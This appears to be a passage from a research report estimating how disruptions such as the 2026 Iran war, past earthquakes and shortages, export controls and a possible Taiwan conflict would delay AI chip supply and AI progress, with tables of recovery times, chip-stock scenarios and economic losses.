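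Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Computers with less memory can take part if each holds only some of a model's layers. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. The model's error stayed close to that of a model trained for comparison on a conventional cluster.

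These methods could help after a disaster that left many smaller data centers working but disabled the largest sites or the fast links between them. Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different generations of chips in one training run, so developers could use older machines. They would still need to obtain the chips, adapt their software and accept some lost efficiency. No one has shown that the methods work for a frontier model with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters.

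Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the earlier stage of training on text. Computers can generate attempts at a task separately, using a copy of the model that is a few updates old, and send only the results to the site that adjusts the parameters. Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The computers that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Most of the work would still be possible with a slow connection between them.

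### Links inside sites, between sites and under the sea

The links inside a data center matter most to training. If a site's internal network fails, its chips can't exchange gradients and the run stops, even if every chip still works. Staff can usually repair such faults by replacing a cable or a switch, and those at large clusters already deal with them every day.

A training run at a single site could continue for weeks without outside connections if the site had electricity, cooling and staff. The training text can be delivered before the run begins, and this takes little network capacity. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, which would fill about 120 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could deliver that in a little over a day. But while the site was cut off, researchers elsewhere couldn't monitor the run or start new experiments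 there, and customers would lose access to any models it hosted.

Losing the links between sites would stop a standard multi-site training run until engineers repaired them or moved the work to one site. With DiLoCo, each site could continue alone for a while, but the sites' copies of the model would drift further apart the longer the links were down. These links mostly run over land, because developers choose sites in the same country or region.

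Losing undersea cables would mainly affect users, remote researchers and foreign customers. Since most AI compute is in the United States, the largest training runs can take place there without sending gradients across an ocean. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200 terabits per second, enough to exchange the trillion-parameter gradient in about a tenth of a second. But a training run split across the Atlantic would need a large share of the cable, which also carries other traffic, and developers have little reason to split a run this way while they can use fiber on land.

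The cable failures in the Red Sea in September 2025 slowed internet connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan, according to NetBlocks, which monitors internet access. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud service that traffic through the Middle East would take longer, and rerouted it. It said other traffic was unaffected. A training run within the United States would not have needed those cables, but a researcher in India using an American data center might have had to wait longer for a response.

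If many undersea cables failed at once, other routes could become congested or stop working. Repairs need specialized ships and can take weeks. In the meantime, American developers would lose some of the foreign revenue that helps pay for new chips, and researchers at the same company on different continents would find it harder to work together. Chip designers in the United States would have trouble working with TSMC's engineers in Taiwan, though they could send the design files by plane.

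Data centers abroad could keep serving nearby customers if they already had copies of the models. A courier could deliver a missing model on a single disk, since a trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 2 terabytes. But developers guard the parameters of their best models closely and might prefer to leave foreign customers with an older version until the cables were working again.

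## What have real disruptions shown so far?

Most of the delays estimated so far come from equations and ordinary lead times. Wars, earthquakes and shortages have interrupted real parts of the supply chain, so they offer a check on those estimates. The check is imperfect because no one can observe how many chips the factories would have made without the disruption. Analysts can only compare output with earlier output or with the companies' forecasts.

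### The Iran war and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, soon stopped. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), this disrupted 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG) and about a third of its helium. Taiwan and South Korea generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas and depend on LNG for that gas. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, to find leaks in vacuum chambers.

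Helium is a by-product of natural gas, so Qatar's exports of both fell together. Iranian strikes also damaged Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar processes its gas. State-owned QatarEnergy said in March that the attacks had disabled 17% of the country's export capacity, according to UA.News' *31 LNG tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz, most from Qatar*. Qatar estimated a lasting 14% cut in its yearly helium exports and said repairs would take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that a return to full operation would take at least three years.

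Iran lifted the blockade in June, when it agreed to extend a ceasefire, but declared the strait shut again about a week later, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that ship-tracking data showed no Qatari LNG crossing in August. In October, Ras Laffan loaded 2.7 million tons of LNG, compared with Qatari exports of nearly 6.2 million tons in February, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*. Chipmakers therefore had an unreliable supply from one of the world's main sources for more than eight months.

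### Could chipmakers outbid other users?

Early warnings were alarming. In March, Tom's Hardware said chip factories were weeks away from being affected by the helium shortage, and its article *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that Taiwan had only 11 days of LNG in reserve. Taiwan also depended unusually heavily on Qatar for helium. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

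In April, Epoch AI argued that the war would probably not interrupt AI chip production, because chipmakers could afford to pay more than almost anyone else. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, that cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of the company's revenue. If the price of electricity doubled, TSMC's operating margin, which is more than 50%, would fall by about 3 percentage points. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%, but Epoch AI estimated that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the factories.

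If a government rations electricity, chip factories can't get more just by paying more. But Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses first, and thought the United States might intervene to make sure Taiwan had enough gas. Taiwan's government said a major LNG producer, which it didn't name, had promised to meet Taiwan's needs.

The argument for helium is similar. Chipmakers use about 20% of the world's helium, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, or 24% in a figure Epoch AI cites. If a third of the supply disappeared, chipmakers could still get their usual amount as long as everyone else used 42% to 44% less.

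Other users did face cuts of about that size. A University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium to cool its magnets was offered half of what it had used the year before. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer in March that it would meet at most half of the customer's normal demand. Spot prices, which apply to helium sold outside long-term contracts, had more than doubled by late March and tripled by October.

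The higher prices also drew helium from elsewhere. American exports rose by 70% after the war began, according to CBS News, and *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) describes how Asia changed suppliers. Some of the extra helium came from underground reserves, which can't fill the gap indefinitely. Chipmakers have few alternatives if the reserves run low, because other non-reactive gases would be far more expensive, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

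### Chip output during the war

TSMC's results support Epoch AI's forecast. In April, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company had several suppliers in different regions and a safety stock of materials (Daily Sabah, 2026). He expected no near-term effect on operations but warned that higher costs could reduce profits, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC reports 58% jump in profit*.

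TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, up 41.2% on a year earlier and above the company's forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4%, up from 59.5% a year earlier. TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth from just over 40% to about 44% and kept its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Revenue was still growing in the eighth month of the war, as the Tribune's *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion* (2026) shows.

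Revenue can rise while output falls if prices rise fast enough. This matters most for memory, because the average price of Samsung's chips in the first nine months of 2026 was 3.7 times the previous year's. SK Hynix's revenue grew by 32% in the third quarter alone, but its DRAM prices rose by almost 30%, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). So most of that quarter's growth came from higher prices.

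Other evidence suggests that production stayed strong. Samsung and SK Hynix were running their production lines nonstop in November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. SK Hynix expected to sell about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. Broadcom doubled its AI chip shipments in the third quarter. SK Hynix (2026) expects memory to stay scarce through 2030, and blames rapidly growing demand, difficult manufacturing and the time it takes to build factories.

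The war could still have reduced AI chip output slightly without changing these figures much. With output growing 2.5-fold a year, a 5% loss, for example, would put production about three weeks behind. But the results do rule out the collapse that the early warnings suggested was close.

### Data centers and investment in the Gulf

Iran also struck data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. Epoch AI describes these as non-AI facilities, so the direct loss to AI research was probably negligible. The strikes are still useful evidence of how long a damaged data center takes to recover.

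AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers meant to fail independently. In March, strikes hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged one in Bahrain. In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole region went offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will likely last at least ten months.

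xAI needed only four months to build a new data center, but it wasn't working in a war zone. A repair takes longer if new strikes can undo the work. The Bahrain site later suffered a cruise missile strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

Most AWS customers had restored their services in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Backups of AI models would also need to be in another region, because in Bahrain even copies in two zones would not have been safe.

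The war may have had a larger effect on planned data centers. In May 2025, the UAE announced a complex that would need 5 GW of power, and officials said OpenAI would eventually take a fifth of it. By September 2026, OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. OpenAI didn't comment, so it is unclear how much of the delay the war caused. The financial risk is high, because a gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion. UAE officials have suggested putting data centers underground or installing drone defenses beside them, which would raise the cost further.

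Even the failure of all the Gulf's projects would probably not delay AI much. Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. If capacity were growing 2.5-fold a year, losing a tenth of all future capacity without replacing it elsewhere would cause a delay of about six weeks. In practice, companies could send many of the chips to other countries, although finding sites with enough power would take time.

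Epoch AI considered losing Gulf money a greater risk than losing data centers. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to raise more from them. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* reported in the spring that three Gulf states were reviewing how they invested their sovereign wealth funds, though Saudi Arabia and the UAE said their long-term plans had not changed. The article also warned that inflation caused by energy prices could raise interest rates and make borrowing harder for AI companies everywhere.

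Worldwide spending still kept growing. Amazon committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). In November, Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, more than the market expected. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen to about half their peaks by then, but investors were mainly worried about Nvidia's orders, the reliability of long-term contracts and a possible oversupply of memory. These figures don't show how much the Gulf funds invested, but they do show that any reduction was too small to stop the growth.

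### Earthquakes, floods and material shortages

Earlier disruptions were mostly shorter than the Iran war, but some affected a larger share of the world's supply:

| Event | What it affected | Time to recover | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Chip factories in Hsinchu | Several days without power, weeks to full production | TSMC's revenue for the year still rose by over 40% |
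| Thai floods, late 2011 | A country with over 40% of hard disk drive production | Two to three quarters | World shipments fell by about 30% in one quarter |
| Neon shortage, 2022 | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | Months, by changing suppliers | World chip sales reached a record for the year |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | TSMC's factories | Over 70% of machines working again within 10 hours | Loss of about NT$3 billion ($92 million) |
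| Spruce Pine mine closures, September 2024 | 70% to 90% of the world's high-purity quartz | Weeks | No known stoppage of chip factories |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | TSMC's factories | Days | Loss of about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) |

The earthquakes of 2024 and 2025 each cost TSMC less than 1% of a quarter's revenue. The 2024 earthquake was almost as strong as the one in 1999, but it struck off the east coast, far from most of the factories, and chipmakers had strengthened their buildings and equipment since 1999. The 2025 earthquake was weaker but closer to TSMC's factories in Tainan, and it ruined more wafers.

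In all three earthquakes, the main buildings and most machines survived. The factories lost the wafers being processed, and engineers had to inspect and readjust the machines. The short recovery times are therefore a poor guide to recovery from the loss of a factory, which would require new buildings and machines.

Shortages of materials do little damage while stocks last. Suppose a factory has a three-month stock of a material. If deliveries fall by a third, the stock lasts nine months. If they fall by half, it lasts six months, which may be enough time to find another supplier.

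When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped production. Chipmakers use neon in the lasers of older lithography machines. The price of neon rose many times over, but factories had stocks and bought more from other countries. By October, SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers. Demand for chips also weakened in the second half of the year, which made the shortage easier to absorb than it might have been during the AI boom.

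In Spruce Pine, North Carolina, Hurricane Helene stopped production of quartz pure enough for the crucibles used to melt silicon. This disrupted a much larger share of world supply than the neon or helium shortages did. But the mines resumed production within weeks, before factories could run out of wafers. A closure of a year or more could have had a very different result.

The Thai floods are the only case in the table in which world output of a finished product fell sharply. Water filled the factories of Western Digital, then one of the two largest makers of disk drives, and those of companies that made parts for its competitors. Average drive prices rose by more than a quarter, and some retail prices doubled. Western Digital restarted production within two months and regained its old capacity by mid-2012. Other manufacturers with working factories couldn't expand quickly enough to prevent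 the shortage.

If AI chip production fell by a similar 30% for one quarter, from the earlier round figure of 5 million H100-equivalents, the loss would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about four weeks of production. That delay is modest because Thailand's factories needed only cleaning, repairs and some new machines.

### Export controls on China

American export controls show what can happen when a shortage of compute lasts for years. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 to cover the slower chips Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and restricted HBM in December 2024. It later relaxed some limits on finished chips.

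China has roughly a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply that a developer with a seventh of its rivals' compute would have models about 9 months behind theirs if it could use the same algorithms. If it had to discover its own algorithms with a seventh of the experiments, it would eventually fall about 17 months behind.

At the beginning of 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). That lag is closer to the first estimate, as one would expect if Chinese developers had much less compute but could learn from American methods. The comparison is rough because national totals don't show how much compute any one company used to train a model.

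DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown how much is possible with limited hardware. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months. The H800 was one of the slower chips Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the amount of data the chips had to exchange and did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. As with other developers, the final training run was only part of the cost of developing the model.

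If the whole world lost most of its chips, it could fall further behind than the 7 months seen in China, where developers could follow others who had plenty of compute. Chinese developers could read published research, study openly available models and concentrate on methods that had already worked. They could also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If every leading developer lost compute at the same time, none would have a better-equipped rival to copy.

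Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad also gave Chinese developers more compute than the controls alone would suggest. A developer that rented enough chips abroad may have suffered much less from the controls than China's share of the world's chips implies.

Other errors could make the lag look shorter than it is. American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so Chinese developers may be further behind the most advanced systems than behind public ones. A model can also do well on benchmarks because its developers prepared it for similar questions. Even so, the controls have clearly not stopped progress in China. Their effect there is much weaker evidence of how fast the leading developers would advance under the same shortage.

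### What the disruptions have in common

All of these disruptions were partial or short. The Iran war left about two thirds of the world's helium supply available, and the neon shortage left about half. The Spruce Pine shutdown stopped most of the world's high-purity quartz production, but only for weeks. The export controls have lasted four years, but they apply only to some countries, and Chinese developers could still get chips in several ways.

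In each disruption, some suppliers were undamaged. Asian chipmakers could buy American helium, and disk drive makers outside the flooded area kept working. After the earthquakes, TSMC still had its engineers and nearly all of its machines.

AI companies could outbid other helium users because they needed only part of the remaining supply. They have much less room to outbid others for HBM and advanced packaging because they already use nearly all of both.

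## What would the loss of Taiwan's chip factories do to AI timelines?

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would cut off a larger share of the AI chip supply than any past disruption, and possibly for longer. China claims Taiwan and has vowed to take control of it, by force if necessary. Most of TSMC's factories are there, and the delay to AI would depend mainly on whether they could reopen afterwards and their engineers could return to work.

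### A blockade, idle fabs or destroyed fabs

In a blockade, Chinese forces would stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan. A Bloomberg Economics study that appeared in Insurance Journal (2026) suggests that China might justify this by announcing a new customs authority with the power to inspect every shipment. Finished chips couldn't leave, and the fabs would run short of imported gas, chemicals and spare parts. Taiwan's government could reserve the remaining electricity for TSMC, but it couldn't replace the other supplies.

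If the blockade ended with the staff and machines still in place, production could probably restart within weeks or months. The factories took weeks to return to full production after the 1999 earthquake.

Even fabs that survived a war undamaged might be unable to run. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason say that the lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff. Under Chinese occupation, engineers might flee or refuse to work, and foreign toolmakers would probably stop sending parts and technicians. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concludes that China couldn't operate captured fabs without American and allied technology. Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, agrees.

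The third possibility is that the fighting destroys the fabs. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets in Taiwan are close to important industrial sites, so even precise strikes could damage chip factories. Replacing them would take years. Even in peacetime, one of TSMC's most advanced plants took about three years to go from the start of construction to volume production, according to EU Cyber Direct.

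### The first months, two years and five years

In all three cases, chips already installed outside Taiwan would keep working, and operators would continue to install chips that had already been delivered. At the end of 2025, about a fifth of the capacity sold was not yet running. With a similar backlog, the capacity in use could grow by up to a quarter after shipments stopped. The increase would be smaller than that because some of those chips would be in Taiwan waiting for assembly into servers.

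After that, few new AI chips would arrive. Huawei would still make its own, and Samsung and Intel could add some. TSMC's Arizona fab could still make wafers, but it will depend on Taiwan to package them until at least 2028. South Korean companies could end up with more high-bandwidth memory than the remaining packaging plants could use.

The calculation below is this report's own and assumes that a tenth of pre-war AI chip output continues. It sets the chip stock at the start of the crisis to 1 and assumes that the stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year without the crisis. After a blockade or an idle period, production resumes at its pre-war level and then grows as fast as before. If the fabs are destroyed, factories elsewhere take five years to restore world output to its pre-war level.

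| | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 1.6 | 6.3 | 98 |
| Six-month blockade | 1.05 | 4.0 | 62 |
| Fabs idle for two years | 1.05 | 1.2 | 16 |
| Fabs destroyed | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

For the first six months, the chip stock is almost the same whether the fabs are blockaded, idle or in ruins. By the fifth year, the blockade leaves the stock about six months behind, two idle years leave it about two years behind, and destruction leaves it almost four years behind. The 98-fold increase assumes that the trend continues, but growth may well slow even without a war. Slower growth would reduce the shortfall in chips but would change the length of the delays much less.

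The delay to AI abilities could be shorter than the delay in chips. By Whitfill and colleagues' equations, three years without any growth in compute would delay AI by a little over two years. Developers could recover some of that time by moving chips from serving customers to research. They could recover much more if AI systems were already doing most AI research and a software-only intelligence explosion were possible. A milestone only a few months away would be delayed very little, because developers would already have most of the chips they needed to reach it.

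### Would recovery take 20 months or 15 years?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay about how a war would affect AI forecasts, gives two very different estimates of the recovery time. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The essay links to a report for this figure without explaining the report's method. The other is that world chip production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

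The 15-year claim comes from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, the introduction to a 2022 podcast. ChinaTalk gives no calculation for the figure. In the podcast, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, says the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind in the worst case, in which Taiwan's engineers are also unavailable.

The two estimates measure different things. A competitor could match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still have only a small part of its capacity, while ChinaTalk's figure covers the total output of the world's chip industry.

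World chip production would fall to the levels of the early 2000s only if many factories outside Taiwan stopped as well. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's fabs would remove 62% of the supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones. Production of AI chips would fall further because of packaging, but it has been growing quickly. At 2.5-fold growth a year, even a 99% loss would return it only to its level five years earlier.

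That could happen if those factories couldn't get supplies. ChinaTalk notes that Taiwanese companies dominate production of some specialized materials. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, the world loses these materials, Taiwanese packaging, Chinese chip exports and much of East Asia's shipping. Production outside China then falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips. Bloomberg Economics models a full year but thinks the war itself might last only a few months. Losses on this scale could last 15 years only if trade stayed broken long after the fighting and no one found substitutes for the Taiwanese materials.

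The survival of the engineers matters most for rebuilding. According to Yadav and Reason, TSMC had about 73,000 employees, far too many to evacuate during an invasion. They consider moving a small group of specialists to Japan or South Korea more feasible, though still unlikely. Some of TSMC's knowledge is already abroad. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, reports that TSMC's overseas fabs are now in high-volume production. The Arizona fab was still under construction in 2022, when ChinaTalk made its estimate, so it is less reasonable now to assume a total loss of TSMC's expertise. But the overseas fabs have always been able to get help from the engineers in Taiwan, and no one knows how well they would run without it.

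The main toolmakers are in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, so most of their factories would probably survive a war confined to East Asia, though Japanese suppliers would be at greater risk. Building enough replacement machines would be harder. Yadav and Reason estimate that TSMC has half of the world's ASML machines. If Taiwan lost nearly all of these, ASML would have to replace almost as many machines as all other chipmakers own combined.

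How South Korea and Japan would fare is less certain. Samsung and SK Hynix would be essential to any recovery because AI chips need their HBM. Bloomberg Economics assumes that South Korean and Japanese ports would lose capacity, and expects the war to reduce South Korea's GDP by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%. Korean fabs also need imported gas for electricity. If they shut down too, there would be a serious shortage of HBM as well as of the chip packaging done in Taiwan.

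Twenty months is therefore plausible for reopening undamaged fabs, or perhaps for a close competitor to improve its technology, but it is too short for replacing TSMC's output. Even TSMC's planned expansion beside existing fabs in Tainan could take that long, and its first Arizona fab took about four and a half years. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed but Korean factories, ASML and some of TSMC's engineers survived, a recovery time of roughly four to seven years would fit the evidence better than either published estimate.

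### Could the war come before advanced AI?

Many AI forecasts leave out a conflict over Taiwan or treat it as a result of competition over AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China considers an invasion or blockade in response to the American lead in compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war could come earlier and for unrelated reasons. China is expanding its military quickly and building special barges for landing troops. Its leader, Xi Jinping, was 72 when the essay appeared and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. He could also decide that waiting would weaken China's position, because its population is aging and its economy is slowing.

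China's claim to Taiwan also predates the island's chip industry, as the Council on Foreign Relations emphasizes. The Council argues that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. Such a crisis could begin in any year, whether or not anyone was close to building advanced AI.

The essay's argument depends partly on how far away advanced AI is. When the essay was written, some of the *AI 2027* forecasters didn't expect AI far more capable than people until the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, which leaves less time for a war to come first.

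Others think that progress in AI could cause the war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that Chinese leaders might attack partly to cut off the United States' chips if they believed it was about to gain a permanent lead in AI. They expect the United States to depend on Taiwan until at least 2030, and less afterwards, so this motive would be strongest in the next few years. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, makes a similar argument and recommends selling American chips to China so that China would also have something to lose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still consider politics the main influence on China's decision, and they doubt that Chinese leaders believe AI as capable as people is imminent.

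Forecasting platforms disagree widely on the probability of an invasion of Taiwan. Around the start of 2026, according to the essay, the play-money prediction market Manifold put the chance at about 22% by the end of 2027 and about 37% before 2030. The essay's author believed that these questions didn't count blockades and that markets on more limited conflicts gave higher odds. The author thought 22% was slightly too high and had bet against it.

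An earlier forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave a 25% chance of a full-scale invasion within ten years and a 50% chance of a blockade. It probably dates from 2024 or 2025. Spread evenly, that 25% is just under 3% a year, while Manifold's 37% before 2030 is about 11% a year. These annual risks differ nearly fourfold, so neither forecast deserves much confidence, and both are too old to reflect more recent events.

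Expert opinion is also divided. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios published between 2013 and 2023. Many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, though not necessarily to invade, while forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics judged that war was probably not imminent but the risk was rising.

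### Would the United States or China lose more?

The United States would start with about seven times as much AI compute as China, and both would lose most of their supply of new chips. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that TSMC made, including smuggled ones. According to the essay on war timelines, the United States would probably end exports to China and crack down harder on smuggling once a war began, which could preserve the American lead.

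China's advantage is that its own factories don't depend on TSMC. The essay thinks they would probably survive a war that wasn't mainly about AI. How quickly China could catch up would then depend on how fast it could expand production. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. At 2.5-fold growth, the world adds chips at a rate of about 92 units a year just before the crisis. If China makes 6% of these, Huawei's share in 2025, it adds 5.5 a year. The table assumes that the United States receives no new chips at all:

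| Growth of Chinese production | Time until China has as much compute as the United States |
|---|---|
| None | 11 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.1 years |
| 2.5-fold every year | 2.7 years |

If the United States obtained as many new chips as China did, the gap wouldn't narrow. The United States could get some from Intel, from Samsung if Korean shipping continued, and from TSMC's Arizona fab once there was somewhere to package them. To reduce dependence on Taiwan, the American government has told companies to buy half of their chips from American fabs or face 100% tariffs, according to TechSpot.

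China would also find it difficult to expand chip production quickly, because export controls already limit its access to foreign memory and chipmaking tools. A war would probably end whatever access remained. China could catch up within a few years only if it solved several manufacturing problems while fighting a war or recovering from one.

An informal simulation shows how much the result depends on this assumption. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an online essay, uses figures from *AI 2027* to model one leading developer each in the US and China. If the invasion happens in March 2026, the two have done equal amounts of computing 37 months after May 2025. But the simulation assumes that growth in American compute slows sharply while Chinese compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If Chinese growth were slower, the American lead would last longer.

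China would gain most if it took control of TSMC with the fabs still running. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military pressure cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. A bidder backed by Chinese state credit then offers to buy 51% of the company, and China promises to protect traffic to and from the island if Taiwan accepts. The fabs would keep their staff, and toolmakers might keep serving the fabs if the toolmakers' governments allowed it. The United States might also loosen its export controls as part of a settlement.

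In Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, the analyst Claus Aasholm suggests that China could benefit from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories, because it would become the world's largest chipmaker if both Taiwan and South Korea stopped production. Aasholm says he isn't an expert on geopolitics and has no indication that China plans this. Becoming the largest chipmaker would give China power over buyers of ordinary chips, but it would not give China the most advanced AI chips.

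China's economy would probably suffer more than America's. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would reduce GDP by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States in the first year. According to SemiWiki, a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a complete halt in Taiwanese chip supplies would reduce GDP by 11% in the United States and by more in China. Neither estimate measures AI research, which could continue through a recession if a government prioritized it.

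### Proposals to destroy the fabs

Some American analysts have proposed that the United States or Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. A 2021 paper in the U.S. Army War College's journal argued that destroying them would make Taiwan costly for China to hold. Robert O'Brien, a former national security advisor, later supported destroying the factories and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany.

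The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes three objections to the threat. It wouldn't deter China, because China wants Taiwan for political reasons and would accept the economic cost. It would help Chinese propagandists present the United States as a danger to Taiwan, which could weaken Taiwanese resistance. It is also unnecessary, since the United States could stop the fabs from working by withholding machines, parts and technical support. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) says the plan would show America's partners that the United States was ready to help blow up their most important industry.

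Yadav and Reason agree that the threat would do little to deter China, but they doubt that the world would maintain sanctions on an economy as large as China's. If sanctions failed, China might eventually get the fabs running. Their doubt mainly concerns broad financial and trade sanctions, which many countries would have to support. But restrictions on chipmaking tools need the cooperation of only a few countries, and the ban on selling EUV machines to China has held for years. The council's third objection is therefore stronger than Yadav and Reason's doubts about sanctions suggest.

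Destroying the fabs would affect AI timelines by removing the chance of an early recovery. In the calculation above, if the fabs reopen after two years, the chip stock after five years is almost six times what it would be if they were destroyed. That difference would disappear if China occupied Taiwan permanently and the fabs never reopened.

### Economic losses and AI investment

Estimates of the wider economic damage vary because they cover different events:

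| Event | Estimated loss to the world economy |
|---|---|
| War between the United States and China over Taiwan | $10.6 trillion in the first year (Bloomberg Economics) |
| Full-scale conflict over Taiwan | $10 trillion (Institute for Economics and Peace) |
| Blockade | $2.7 trillion (Institute for Economics and Peace) |
| Invasion that halts TSMC's production | Up to $1 trillion a year for the first few years (Avril Haines, then the U.S. Director of National Intelligence) |

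The institute's figures come from its website, Vision of Humanity, and Haines's was reported by Silicon UK. Bloomberg Economics' total is much higher than hers partly because it includes the end of trade between the United States and China, disrupted shipping and a financial crisis. Bloomberg also assumes that industries cut production in proportion to their loss of chips. Stockpiles could reduce the damage, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP, rather than the 9.6% in the main estimate.

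AI companies would find it harder to raise money. BCA Research, an investment research firm, expects the S&P 500 index of American shares to fall by 40% in a full war and 10% in a blockade, according to Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026). The largest technology companies make up more than 30% of the index. Bloomberg Economics warns that its model may underestimate the financial damage, because American markets and business investment depend heavily on optimism about AI.

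In the first months, a shortage of money would probably delay AI less than the shortage of chips, since there would be little new hardware to buy. Companies that owned chips could also charge more to rent them, if their customers could still pay. Money would matter more once production resumed. If buyers then spent 40% less on chips than they otherwise would have, and their spending grew at its old rate from there, the chip supply would fall about seven months further behind. A 10% cut would set it back about six weeks. Investment wouldn't necessarily fall as far as share prices, but a loss of confidence could delay AI for as long as the blockade that caused it.

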